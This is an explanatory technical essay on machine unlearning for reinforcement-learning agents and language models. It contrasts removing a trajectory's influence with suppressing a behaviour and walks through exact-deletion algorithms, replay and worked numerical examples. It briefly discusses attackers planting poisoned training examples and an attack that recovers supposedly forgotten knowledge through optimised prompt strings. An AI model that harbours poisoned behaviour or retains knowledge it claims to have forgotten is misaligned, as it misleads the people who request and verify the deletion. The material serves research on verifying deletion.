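# Removing the influence of training trajectories versus suppressing behaviour in reinforcement learning

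## What it means for a trained agent to forget

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a warehouse floor, and receives a number called the reward after each action. To collect more reward over time, it adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it acts. Its experience therefore leaves traces in those parameters.

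After an agent has been trained, somebody may want part of its training experience removed. Research on such requests is called machine unlearning, a name researchers have used for two different aims. Influence removal brings a model to what it would have been if certain data had never entered its training. Behaviour suppression changes a model so that it stops showing a behaviour, regardless of what its parameters still carry. An agent can lose all influence of a recorded run and still act exactly as before, or stop acting in a certain way while its parameters keep the influence of the run that taught it to.

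### Basic terms

A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded in one run of an agent. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. Many agents take the action with the highest estimate.

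In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, it learns while interacting with its environment, so its policy affects the data it later learns from.

A deletion request splits the training data into a forget set, which is the data someone asks to have deleted, and a retain set, which is the rest. The retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set, is the standard of comparison. Much of the literature calls such retraining the "gold standard". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps that phrase in quotation marks, partly because retraining guarantees little about what the new model will produce. Retraining is also often too expensive for large models.

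Researchers look for alternatives to full retraining because it takes so much computation. Exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as training without the deleted data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Approximate unlearning edits the trained model, using less computation than retraining, and aims for a result close to the retrained model. To check a deletion, researchers often use membership inference, a test meant to detect whether given data was in a model's training set.

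### Two reasons to forget

The legal reason to make an agent forget is a person's right to erasure. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires whoever controls personal data to erase it "without undue delay" when the person asks and one of six grounds applies. For example, the person may have withdrawn consent when no other legal basis remains, or the controller may have processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair.

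The duty to forget applies to the training data, not to the agent's behaviour. Suppose a company trains a driving agent on logs from its customers' cars, and one customer withdraws her consent. Her trajectories are the forget set. She has no say over whether the agent brakes early or late, and changing how it brakes does not meet her request if its parameters still reflect her logs. Influence removal meets her request by producing the agent that the company would have had without her logs.

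All this assumes that the duty to erase covers trained models, which Article 17 does not mention. Bogen and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers commonly read it that way, but the legal question is still open. They think that reading the article to require destroying a model built from thousands of people's data because of one request would probably go too far. In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) lists "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among measures that go beyond what the law requires, without choosing between the two. In *AI and GDPR*, the French regulator CNIL accepts that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request.

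An agent that has merely stopped acting on someone's data is much like a crossed-out entry in a paper register, although a neural network does not store information as a register does. A pending case concerns such an entry. The Diocese of Ghent crossed out a former Catholic's details in its baptismal register but left them readable, and Belgium's data protection authority ordered it to erase them. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), an Advocate General at the EU's top court advised in October 2026 that the Church must obscure the identifying details if the national court finds erasure due. Her opinion does not bind the court. The rules may also change. Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces the member states' negotiating position on amending EU data protection law. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin say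 the amendments would simplify, among other things, how organisations handle unfounded or excessive requests.

When the reason for forgetting is safety, the request starts from a behaviour, often with no data identified. For example, an operator may want a warehouse robot to stop cutting through a pedestrian lane. The operator could try to find and delete the trajectories that taught the shortcut, but the robot may have learned it from many runs, and any that the operator misses can continue to reinforce it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms that coped when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it held only some of them.

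Even complete deletion does not guarantee a change in behaviour, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image model's training data, and the retrained model might still draw something resembling him. The robot's operator wants behaviour suppression, so that the robot stops taking the shortcut even if a retrained robot would still take it.

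Safety does call for removal in one kind of case, where an attacker has planted poisoned examples in the training data. If the developer has found them all, the forget set contains every example that induced the unwanted behaviour, and a model retrained without that set should lose the behaviour. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites tests across several attack types and model architectures in which existing methods for removing such behaviour without retraining often failed.

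### An agent that goes left or right

Suppose an agent has a single decision, left or right. It records past returns and goes whichever way has the higher average. Left has returned 10, 8, 9 and 9, an average of 9, and right has returned 5, so the agent goes left.

Now someone asks for the run that returned 10 to be deleted. Exact removal is easy here because it only requires deleting the entry and averaging the rest, which gives (8 + 9 + 9) / 3, or about 8.67. That is still above 5, so the agent still goes left, as a retrained agent would. The deletion is complete, but nobody could detect it by watching the agent.

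Suppose an engineer answers the same request by suppression, putting a penalty of more than 4 on left and leaving the stored average unchanged. The agent now goes right and collects 5, when it could have expected almost 9 by going left. A retrained agent would still go left, even though going right looks much more like forgetting from outside. The stored average also still includes the deleted run, whose return can be recovered by anyone who knows the other three: 4 × 9 − (8 + 9 + 9) = 10. After exact removal, the new average does not allow this unless someone also kept the old one.

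Deleting runs is an equally poor way to suppress a behaviour. Suppose going left is dangerous and the agent should avoid it. Every left run returned at least 8, so as long as any of them remains, the average for left stays above 5 and the agent still goes left. Once all four are deleted, the agent has no estimate for left, and its choice depends on the value its designer gave to untried actions. If that value is 0, the agent goes right. If the designer chose 20 to encourage exploration, it goes left again.

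Exact removal can also create a behaviour. If the record instead shows returns of 2 and 7 for left, an average of 4.5, and right is still at 5, the agent goes right. Deleting the 2 raises the average for left to 7, so the agent starts going left.

| Returns from left | What happens to the agent | Average for left | Average for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 9, 9 | Nothing | 9 | 5 | Left |
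| 10, 8, 9, 9 | Exact removal of the 10 | 8.67 | 5 | Left |
| 10, 8, 9, 9 | Suppression of going left | 9 | 5 | Right |
| 2, 7 | Nothing | 4.5 | 5 | Right |
| 2, 7 | Exact removal of the 2 | 7 | 5 | Left |

The last row is correct by the standard of deletion, since a retrained agent would also go left. But if the return of 2 recorded an accident, complying with a lawful deletion request has removed the agent's only warning. An operator who must honour the request and also keep the agent out of danger has to remove the run and then suppress the behaviour that its removal brings out. The arithmetic holds all the other runs fixed, as offline learning does. An online agent that had never received the 2 might have gone left more often and collected different returns.

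### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Cao and Yang coined "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget given data along with whatever they had derived from it. With generative AI, the term broadened to include controlling what a model outputs, and Bogen and colleagues give a plausible account of why. A classifier picks from a short, fixed list of labels, so people worry little about what else it might output. A model that generates text or images can produce almost anything, so people began to ask for control over its output.

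One response is to use "unlearning" broadly and classify the methods by intention, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) do for language models in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey). Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set. Suppression-intended methods restrict the output and accept that the model may still encode that knowledge. Examples include training the model to answer "I don't know", steering its internal activations somewhere harmless, and adding an instruction to the prompt. The distinction matters in practice because data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

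A method intended to remove the influence of data may not do so, though. The main such method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer y when the prompt is x. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, in the hope of reversing what the data did. If x is a state and y is the action recorded there, the same objective makes a policy less likely to repeat what it did in the forget set. Applied to the run that returned 10, it would push the agent towards going right, away from what a retrained agent does.

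Ren and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that gradient ascent hides knowledge in language models without removing it. Much of it comes from TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of those facts. After gradient ascent, the model makes up an answer when asked a full question from the forget set, but it can still answer correctly when given only part of the question. In another experiment, attackers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by optimising strings of text to append to the prompt. Further training on related but harmless material can also restore the knowledge.

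Researchers compared the model's internal representations of forgotten questions, retained questions, and questions it had never seen, all from the same synthetic source. If the forgotten data had left no trace, its representations should have resembled those of the never-seen questions. After gradient ascent, the retained and never-seen questions were still close together, but the forgotten ones were far from both. Ren and colleagues conclude that forgotten data acts as a signal that makes the model behave as if ignorant when it appears in the prompt. Consistent with this, putting a forgotten question next to an ordinary one also spoils the answer to the ordinary one.

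A successful recovery does not always prove that the knowledge was still there. One attack, which directly adjusts the numerical inputs to the network, is powerful enough to extract text the model never saw. But evidence from image classifiers agrees with the survey. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods by steering the network's intermediate features and checking whether the forgotten class came back. It largely did for most of the methods. None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning, so they only give reason to suspect that the same is true of agents.

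Yoon and colleagues take a stricter view. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the baseline, and to use other names (suppression, editing, alignment) for the rest. Their main reason is that the other requests require a policy decision about what the model should do. "Forget how to make bombs" requires somebody to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove as well, whereas a forget set is a list, and whether its influence is gone does not depend on anyone's preferences.

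They also blame the loose usage for bad measurement. Many benchmarks score forgetting by how little a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, so a model that refuses every question scores perfectly. A model retrained without the deleted data is what deletion aims to reproduce, yet it might well score worse because it can get partway to the answer from other sources. TOFU supplies a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers that use the benchmark leave that model out.

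Such scores can also miss what the model gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and then has to unlearn them. The model can refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the general skill it learned from it. If a model retrained without the traces would lack that skill, the traces still influence the original model. Similarly, a robot that learned to balance from someone's recordings could stop performing the particular movements in them but keep the balancing skill.

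Yoon and colleagues consider five objections to this position that have some force. One is that the real danger is often exposure, in which case a model that reliably withholds the information is enough. They agree, but want the result called non-disclosure. Another is that retraining a large model just to get a baseline is often impossible. They answer that researchers can use a stated proxy, such as a checkpoint from before the data was added, or make a weaker claim. A third is that a retrained model may not be what anybody wants, since it can invent answers where it has lost evidence, or give the "forgotten" answer because the same fact appears in the retain set. The left/right agent is an example, because it still goes left. They reply that anyone who wants something else wants a policy. This is a fair point about terminology, but it leaves open whether a developer should try to match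 a retrained model or implement a policy.

They agree that work on policy-driven requests, which some consider a natural sense of "make the model forget", is valuable, but reply that the shared label obscures what this work guarantees. They consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence. This compromise brings them fairly close to Ren and colleagues, who doubt that commercial uses always need true removal but still want research to pursue it.

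Triantafillou and colleagues also use two terms, but assign them the opposite way. They propose "untraining" for deleting the influence of given examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept of which the forget set is only a sample. They argue by analogy that training fits a model to a finite set of examples, while learning means generalising beyond them, so unlearning should generalise beyond the forget set. Untraining therefore aims to match a model retrained without the forget set, while unlearning aims to match one retrained without any training examples of the behaviour.

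How much untraining changes a model depends on how much the deleted examples influenced it. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model predicts it correctly after training on all the data, minus that probability after training on all the data except that example. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example. When both are low, untraining leaves the model as it was. When only memorisation is high, untraining worsens predictions on the deleted example and little else. When both are high, it also worsens predictions on other examples. The agent's choice was decided by the run that returned 2 and barely affected by the run that returned 10.

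Under this proposal, the right test depends on the goal. Membership inference suits untraining, but Triantafillou and colleagues consider it the wrong test for a safety goal, because a model may show no trace of the forget set yet have learned the same dangerous behaviour from similar examples elsewhere. The proposal's weakness is its reliance on S-full. Developers can seldom list every example of a behaviour, and for a general ability such as detecting edges in images there may be no sensible list to make, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

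Unlearning in this sense still aims to match a retrained model, so it differs from behaviour suppression. For the left/right agent, it means deleting all four left runs, but the agent will still go left if untried actions are assigned a high enough value. An operator who needs the agent never to go left has to specify that directly.

Neither proposal specifies what "retrained without the data" means in an actual training run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that the phrase can describe more than one model. Training code feeds examples to a model in small batches. After a deletion, a developer can leave the deleted examples' places empty or regroup the remaining examples to fill the gaps. Both procedures use the same retained data, but in tests on a language model with 160 million parameters, they produced different final parameters in all four deletions.

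## Deleting one user's data exactly

To match a retrained model exactly, a developer must first specify which retrained model to match. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Arora, 2026) specifies this for an online agent that serves a queue of users, such as an app that recommends treatments. Each user takes up one episode, a run with a fixed number of steps. When a user asks for deletion, the agent should become what it would have been if a dummy user had taken that user's place in the queue.

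Their method aims only to remove the data's influence. Most deletions leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was, and the researchers prove that these deletions are still complete.

### A user as a tree of responses

The data an online agent records about a user depends on the agent's own actions. Suppose an app recommends one of two treatments to a patient, three times in a row. There are eight possible sequences of recommendations, and the log contains the patient's responses to only one. If different patients had used the app earlier, it might have chosen another sequence and recorded other responses. The logs alone therefore cannot determine what would have happened without an earlier patient.

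*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by representing each user as a tree. The branches are the actions the agent might take, and the tree records the states and rewards the user would return after every possible sequence of actions. With A actions and H steps there are A^H sequences, and the agent observes only one path from the root to a leaf. For four actions and ten steps, that is one path out of more than a million. Although nobody sees the whole tree, it gives a definite meaning to "what this user would have done under another policy".

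Definition 2.1 of Nguyen and Arora can now be put in symbols. Let Z = (z₁, …, z_T) be the queue of T users, and let Z′ be the same queue with user z_t replaced by a fixed dummy user z′. Let A be the learning algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Unlearning is exact if, for every queue, every position t and every set E of possible outputs,

P[U(A(Z), t) ∈ E] = P[A(Z′) ∈ E].

Learning from everyone and then deleting user t must produce each possible result with the same probability as learning from the queue with a dummy user in place of user t. The dummy can be any user whose data is unrelated to user t's. Because the agent also learns from the dummy's data, this is slightly different from comparing against a run with one user fewer.

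The output includes every policy the agent used and any data it saved to help with later deletions. This rules out the leak in the left/right example, where a stored average revealed a deleted return even though the agent's choice had changed. In *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, Ullah and Arora (2023) use "weak unlearning" for a guarantee that covers the model but not the saved data.

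### Making the old run reusable

Rerunning the agent with the dummy in place would satisfy the definition but take a lot of computation. Subtracting the user's contribution takes less, but it fails after the first step. Ullah and Arora show why with gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model in many small steps. The deleted example's contribution to the first step is easy to subtract, but doing so changes the model, and every later step was computed from the old one. The same problem arises with an agent, because each user affects the policy that later users meet.

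The way round it comes from Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*. They add randomness to learning so that no one person's data changes the probabilities of the results by much. The measure is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

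An algorithm is ρ-TV-stable if this distance is at most ρ whenever two queues differ in one user. With ρ = 0.01, including the user changes the probability of any result by at most one percentage point.

Stability makes it possible to reuse the trained agent. That agent is a draw from P, the distribution with the user in the queue, and the operator needs one from Q, the distribution with the dummy. A coupling draws from two distributions jointly so that each draw, on its own, still has the right distribution. A maximal coupling makes the two draws identical as often as possible, with probability 1 − TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.01, the operator can keep the same agent as a draw from Q 99% of the time.

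The deletion can be exact even though the policy in service afterwards is often the one that learned from the deleted user. The definition concerns the probability of each possible policy, so no single agent can satisfy or violate it. The run with the dummy could have produced the same policy, and the procedure keeps that policy just often enough to match the probabilities for that run.

### Noisy counts and the deletion test

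Nguyen and Arora make an agent stable by restricting what it can learn from. After each episode, the agent reduces the trajectory to counts: which action it took in which state at which step, which state came next, and how much reward followed. The policy depends on past users only through the running totals of these counts, called prefix sums, with noise added.

The noise comes from a binary tree separate from the trees that represent users. Each leaf holds one user's counts, and each higher node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. Every node has its own fixed draw of Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve). To compute a prefix sum (the total for users 1 to k), the agent adds as few nodes as possible. For the first seven users, it adds the node for users 1 to 4, the node for users 5 and 6, and the leaf for user 7, so the sum includes three draws of noise. With a million users,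 a prefix sum needs only about 20 nodes. A user's data also appears in only about 20 nodes, those on the path from the user's leaf to the root, so deleting it requires checking few nodes.

The agent turns the noisy totals into a policy by working backwards from the last step of an episode. It values an action by adding its average reward, the expected value of the next state, and a bonus. The bonus allows for small samples and the added noise, and is larger for actions the agent has tried less often, to encourage exploration. If an action's noisy count falls below a threshold, the agent gives that action the highest possible value. It then takes the action with the highest value.

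When user t asks for deletion, the algorithm first obtains the dummy's counts under the policies in use at that point. It then walks from the user's leaf to the root. At each node it replaces the user's counts in the true sum with the dummy's, which changes the sum from v to v′. It then has to decide whether the old noisy value ṽ can stay. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps ṽ if that number is no greater than

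(density of ṽ under a bell curve centred on v′) / (density of ṽ under a bell curve centred on v).

If a single count is 40 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 10, the noisy value might be 47. Replacing the user lowers the true count to 39. A noisy value of 47 is about 0.93 times as likely with a true count of 39 as with 40, so the algorithm keeps it with a probability of 93%. A noisy value of 33 would have been more likely with a true count of 39, so the algorithm would always have kept it. Averaged over all possible noise, the algorithm rejects the noisy value about 4% of the time.

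When the test fails, the algorithm replaces ṽ with its reflection, v′ + v − ṽ, here 39 + 40 − 47 = 32. The old value was 7 above the old centre, and the new value is 7 below the new one. The test keeps the old noisy values in the overlap between the two bell curves, since they serve equally well for both, and rejects only the excess of the old curve over the new one. The reflection moves that excess to where the new curve is higher than the old one, so the resulting values follow the new curve exactly.

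### Asking later users again

If every test on the path succeeds, all the noisy totals and policies stay the same. The run with the dummy would have given later users the same recommendations, and their recorded responses are the ones they would have given, so the deletion is complete without retraining.

A failed test changes a noisy total, and therefore the policy that some later user would have interacted with. Suppose there are eight users and the third asks for deletion. If the test fails at the third user's leaf, learning restarts with user 4. If it fails at the node for users 1 to 4 or the node for users 3 and 4, learning restarts with user 5. If it fails only at the root, none of the eight is affected.

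Restarting means running the original learning algorithm again from that user onwards. For each later user, the algorithm queries what Nguyen and Arora call the environment oracle, which takes the user and the current policies and returns the counts from a new interaction. This is recollection, in which the changed agent gathers its later data anew instead of copying or estimating it from the old log. Replay, which holds the later data fixed, would not meet the definition, because users gave the old responses to the old policies.

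A simulator can serve as the oracle. With real patients, the company has only one path from each tree and would have to repeat treatment for everyone after the restart point, but their earlier treatment may change how they respond. The theorem counts only the computation needed for retraining, which could be less expensive than treating the patients again.

A company without such an oracle cannot make deletion exact by completing only the deletions whose tests succeed, because the equality in the definition holds over successes and failures together. If it fell back on the old responses when a test failed, the outcome would match the exact procedure whenever the tests succeeded, so its distribution would be off by at most the probability of failure. That would be a respectable approximate guarantee, but not the one in the theorem.

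### The price of a cheap deletion

Nguyen and Arora put the expected computation for a deletion at ρ√(ln T) times that of retraining from scratch. With ρ = 0.01 and T = one million episodes, a deletion takes about 3.7% of the computation of a full retraining on average, though most deletions take almost none and a few take a great deal. About 27 separate requests would be expected to take as much computation as one full retraining.

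The 3.7% figure omits a constant. The theorem bounds the probability of retraining by ρ√(2 log₂ T), which is 6.3% for the same numbers, though an intermediate step in the proof supports a bound roughly half as large. Retraining also starts partway through the queue, which saves more computation when the deleted user came late in it.

Making ρ smaller reduces the computation needed for deletion but makes learning worse. The standard deviation of the noise is B√(log₂ T)/(√2 ρ), where B is the most that one user can change the counts, so dividing ρ by ten makes the noise ten times larger. Nguyen and Arora take B to be √(3H), because an episode has at most three non-zero entries per step. But the counts from two users who pass through entirely different states can differ by √(6H), which affects the constants but not the rates of growth.

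The cost to learning is measured by regret, the total reward the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best possible policy. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A/ρ,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first two terms are the cost of learning without any provision for deletion. Only the third contains ρ, and it grows as ρ shrinks.

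With five states, two actions, five steps per episode and a million episodes, the first term is about 79,000 and the second about 6,000, whatever the value of ρ, excluding constants and logarithms. An agent that earned no reward would have a regret of at most 5 million.

| ρ | Expected cost of a deletion, as a share of retraining | Regret term that depends on ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 28,000 |
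| 0.035 | 13% | 79,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.7% | 280,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.37% | 2,800,000 |

The third term equals the first when ρ = √(HS³A/T), which is 0.035 here. At that setting, stability does not change the order of the regret. This value of ρ falls as T grows, so as the agent serves more users, a deletion takes a smaller fraction of the computation needed for retraining. The absolute amount of computation still rises, roughly with the square root of T.

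Some of this extra regret is unavoidable. Nguyen and Arora prove that every ρ-TV-stable agent must, on some problems, have regret of at least the order of H√(SAT) + SAH/ρ. For example, an agent may repeatedly choose between a few options, one of which is worse than the best by a gap Δ. Stability means that each result from that option can shift the agent's behaviour only slightly. If the agent tries it only a few times, it would act much the same even if the option were really the best one, and would then lose reward indefinitely. To do well in both situations, the agent must, with a probability of at least one half, try the worse option at least 1/(16ρΔ) times, which is about 63 times when ρ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1. Each try loses Δ, so the loss per option is proportional to 1/ρ regardless of the gap.

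The researchers extend this to reinforcement learning by building a problem in which each starting state is a separate choice of this kind, and a single action fixes the reward for the rest of the episode. They give different starting states separate outcomes, so nothing learned in one helps in another. They think the earlier proof by Vietri and colleagues has a gap because its starting states share outcomes, though it is easy to fix.

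Nguyen and Arora call their algorithm nearly optimal, which is fair for its dependence on ρ. But the upper and lower bounds on how much stability reduces performance differ by a factor of H^1.5 × S, about 56 in the example. Nobody yet knows how much of that gap a better algorithm could close.

Differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about one user from what the others see, similarly increases the regret of Vietri and colleagues' agent. The increase is of the order of H³S²A/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ρ set equal to ε, Nguyen and Arora's term is smaller by a factor of √H, but stability is also a weaker guarantee. A program that published its users' logs with a probability of 1% and otherwise printed nothing would be 0.01-TV-stable, but it would not be private. A company that wants to protect users who have not asked for deletion needs a separate guarantee.

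### Where the proof stops

The proof covers agents with finitely many states and actions, few enough to keep a separate count for each combination. It does not cover deep networks, whose parameters mix the influence of all users and cannot be rebuilt from a table of counts. Nguyen and Arora suggest that deletion might be manageable for simpler function approximators, for example by storing a matrix of summary statistics for linear models, but they have no general result. For deep offline agents, methods such as TrajDeleter delete trajectories only approximately.

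Storage grows with the number of episodes because the tree keeps a leaf for every user. Each node stores a true and a noisy version of 2SAH + S²AH counts, which is 350 counts in the small example. For a million users, the tree stores more than a billion numbers, even when the agent has only five states. It is an open question whether exact unlearning is possible with storage that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

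Ullah and Arora also require deletion requests to be independent of the randomness in learning, and Nguyen and Arora likewise assume that users arrive without regard to the algorithm. Real users may ask to be deleted because of something the agent did to them. Their requests would then depend on that randomness, and the equality of distributions might not hold.

The problem is easier when the log is fixed, because no later user has to respond to a changed policy. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies how to delete individual data points from an agent that repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns only from recorded results. The paper describes unlearning for decision-making as largely unexplored.

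### Replaying the training of a language model

Exact deletion from a language model requires no new data collection, because text does not change in response to the model trained on it. Abdullah X's experiments showed that leaving gaps where examples were deleted produces a different model from regrouping the remaining examples. Abdullah X chooses to leave gaps and reproduces the resulting model bit for bit. The method reruns the logged training and replaces each deleted example with a fixed dummy sequence of weight zero, which, unlike the dummy user, contributes nothing to learning.

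Exact replay needs a detailed record made during the original training. For each small batch of examples, a 32-byte entry stores the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update), the position in the sequence of updates and a few checks against corruption. A separate list records the example identifiers in order. The developer also needs the retained data, the same software and type of hardware, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its optimizer) from before any deleted example was used. The checkpoint includes the optimizer, which turns errors into parameter updates, because it keeps running averages, and two models with equal parameters but different averages would diverge if training continued.

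For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log entries and the list took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The list keeps the identifiers of deleted examples. Abdullah X warns that this may conflict with a deletion policy if an identifier reveals who someone is. A developer who did not keep these records cannot use the method afterwards.

If two runs start from the same saved state, receive the same numerical inputs at every step, and each step is deterministic, they end in the same state. Showing that real training software behaves this way is harder. Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples from the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the replay matched a separately executed reference run in all 2,775,208,960 stored values and in the optimizer. The replay also matched exactly in a second experiment, which removed 400 of the 4,000 examples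 in TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, from the training of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters. The reference run and the replay shared most of their code, so a shared bug could go unnoticed. All the tests used a single graphics processor, whereas large models train on many.

Replaying the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training to delete data exactly took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original 3,183. Replay has to start before the first deleted example, so if m examples are scattered at random, the expected share of training to be rerun is about m/(m + 1). Deleting one example means rerunning half of the training on average, and deleting 20 means rerunning 95%. Nguyen and Arora's agent avoids most of this retraining because its noise lets it keep the old result. A bit-for-bit standard does not allow that once the deleted data has changed even one parameter.

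Abdullah X also ran a standard set of behavioural tests on the TOFU model but draws no conclusion from them about forgetting. The model gave the correct answers about the deleted authors an average probability of 0.168 before the deletion and 0.167 after it. Nobody had tested the model before it trained on TOFU, so the tests cannot show how much it had learned about those authors, and the lack of change is not evidence that the deletion failed. The model may have learned very little, because it gave the correct answers about the retained authors a probability of only 0.165, against 0.880 for the benchmark's official reference model. That reference model came from a different training run, so it cannot serve as the missing control. The two final states would match just as exactly if the model had learned nothing from the 400 examples.

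## Removing an observation when the agent gathers its own data

When an agent gathers its own data, there are two ways to obtain "the model without this observation". One is to replay a log, as Abdullah X did for a language model. The other is re-collection, in which the changed agent gathers its later data again.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both and works out when they differ. Data attribution means estimating how particular training data affected a model. To remove an observation's influence without retraining, an operator first has to know what that influence was.

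### Replay and recollection

Rege describes learning as a sequence of T rounds. In each round the agent interacts with its environment, for example by taking an action and receiving a reward, and then updates its parameters. A weight w_t, which is 1 in ordinary training, sets how strongly the agent learns from round t. Setting w_t to 0 removes what the agent learned in that round, but the interaction still took place. If a patient took a treatment in that round, for example, her later condition may still reflect it. Nguyen and Arora's standard for exact deletion in finite problems goes further, because it replaces her with a dummy user.

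Let F be a number that describes the final agent, such as the probability that it takes a certain action. Replay keeps the whole log fixed and repeats the updates with w_t = 0:

replay influence = F(w_t = 1, old log) − F(w_t = 0, old log).

Recollection keeps the log fixed only up to and including round t. After that, each version of the agent gathers its own data, and the influence is the difference between the expected results:

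recollection influence = E[F(w_t = 1, data gathered with w_t = 1)] − E[F(w_t = 0, data gathered with w_t = 0)].

Rege calls this quantity the interventional target. It is an average over possible futures, so an operator who reran the changed agent once would see only one of those futures.

The two definitions agree when later data does not depend on the agent's parameters. Every future is then as likely with the observation as without it, so recollection gives the same result as replay averaged over the possible futures. Offline reinforcement learning has only one possible future, so no averaging is needed.

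### A two-round example

The difference already appears in a bandit, an agent that repeatedly chooses between a few options, or "arms". In Rege's version there are two arms, and the agent draws arm 1 with probability p. After each draw it updates p by

logit(new p) = logit(p) + ηwR/p, if it drew arm 1,

logit(new p) = logit(p) − ηwR/(1 − p), if it drew arm 0.

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), η is the step size, w is the weight and R is the reward. Dividing by the probability of the draw gives rare draws larger updates, which makes up for their rarity.

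Suppose both arms always give a reward of 1, η is 0.5 and p starts at 0.5. In round 1 the agent draws arm 1. The logit of 0.5 is 0, and the update adds 0.5/0.5 = 1 to it, so p rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the agent does not learn from round 1, p stays at 0.5.

Suppose the log shows arm 1 again in round 2. Replay uses that draw whether or not round 1 is removed. With round 1, the logit becomes 1 + 0.5/0.731 = 1.684, which gives a final probability of 0.843 for arm 1. Without round 1, the logit becomes 0 + 0.5/0.5 = 1, which gives 0.731. Under replay, round 1 therefore raised the final probability of arm 1 by about 0.11.

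Recollection must also account for the possibility that the agent draws arm 0 in round 2. The logit would then be 1 − 0.5/0.269 = −0.859 with round 1, giving a final p of 0.298. Without round 1, it would be 0 − 0.5/0.5 = −1, giving a final p of 0.269.

| Draw in round 2 | Its probability, with round 1 | Final p, with round 1 | Its probability, without round 1 | Final p, without round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
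| Arm 1 | 0.731 | 0.843 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Arm 0 | 0.269 | 0.298 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| Average | | 0.697 | | 0.5 |

The recollection influence is 0.697 − 0.5, or about 0.20, nearly twice the replay influence.

Rege proves that recollection influence always equals replay influence averaged over the possible futures, plus a correction for the change in how likely those futures are. In the example, average replay influence is 0.731 × (0.843 − 0.731) + 0.269 × (0.298 − 0.269), or about 0.09. The correction is (0.731 − 0.5) × (0.731 − 0.269), or about 0.11. More than half of round 1's influence on the agent therefore came from changing which arm the agent was likely to draw next.

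If an operator deletes round 1 and replays the remaining data, the agent ends at 0.731, whereas an agent that had never learned from round 1 would end at 0.5 on average. The replayed agent still learns from the second draw of arm 1, which round 1 had made more likely. Retained data can therefore carry the influence of deleted data, and can even bring back a forgotten behaviour.

Rege mostly studies the effect of very small changes to the weight, because derivatives are easier to analyse than full removal. For round 1, the derivatives are 0.11 for replay and 0.17 for recollection, so the derivative understates the effect of full removal under recollection.

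### When the two have opposite signs

Rege also proves that replay can get the direction of an influence wrong. In the proof, the agent starts with probability p = 1/4 of drawing arm 1, draws it and receives a reward of 1. The first step size is (ln 3)/4, which raises p to exactly 1/2. The second step size can be anything above 1, say 2. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 almost always does, say 95% of the time.

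If the agent draws arm 1 in round 2, its logit goes from 0 to 2/0.5 = 4, and the final p is 0.982. If the agent had learned slightly more from round 1, it would enter round 2 with p = 0.51. Its logit would start 0.04 higher, but the update would shrink from 4 to 2/0.51 = 3.92, so the final p would be slightly lower. The final p would also be lower if the agent drew arm 0 and received a reward, because the downward update would grow. It would be higher only if the agent drew arm 0 and received no reward. Averaged over the three cases, the replay influence of round 1 is −0.012.

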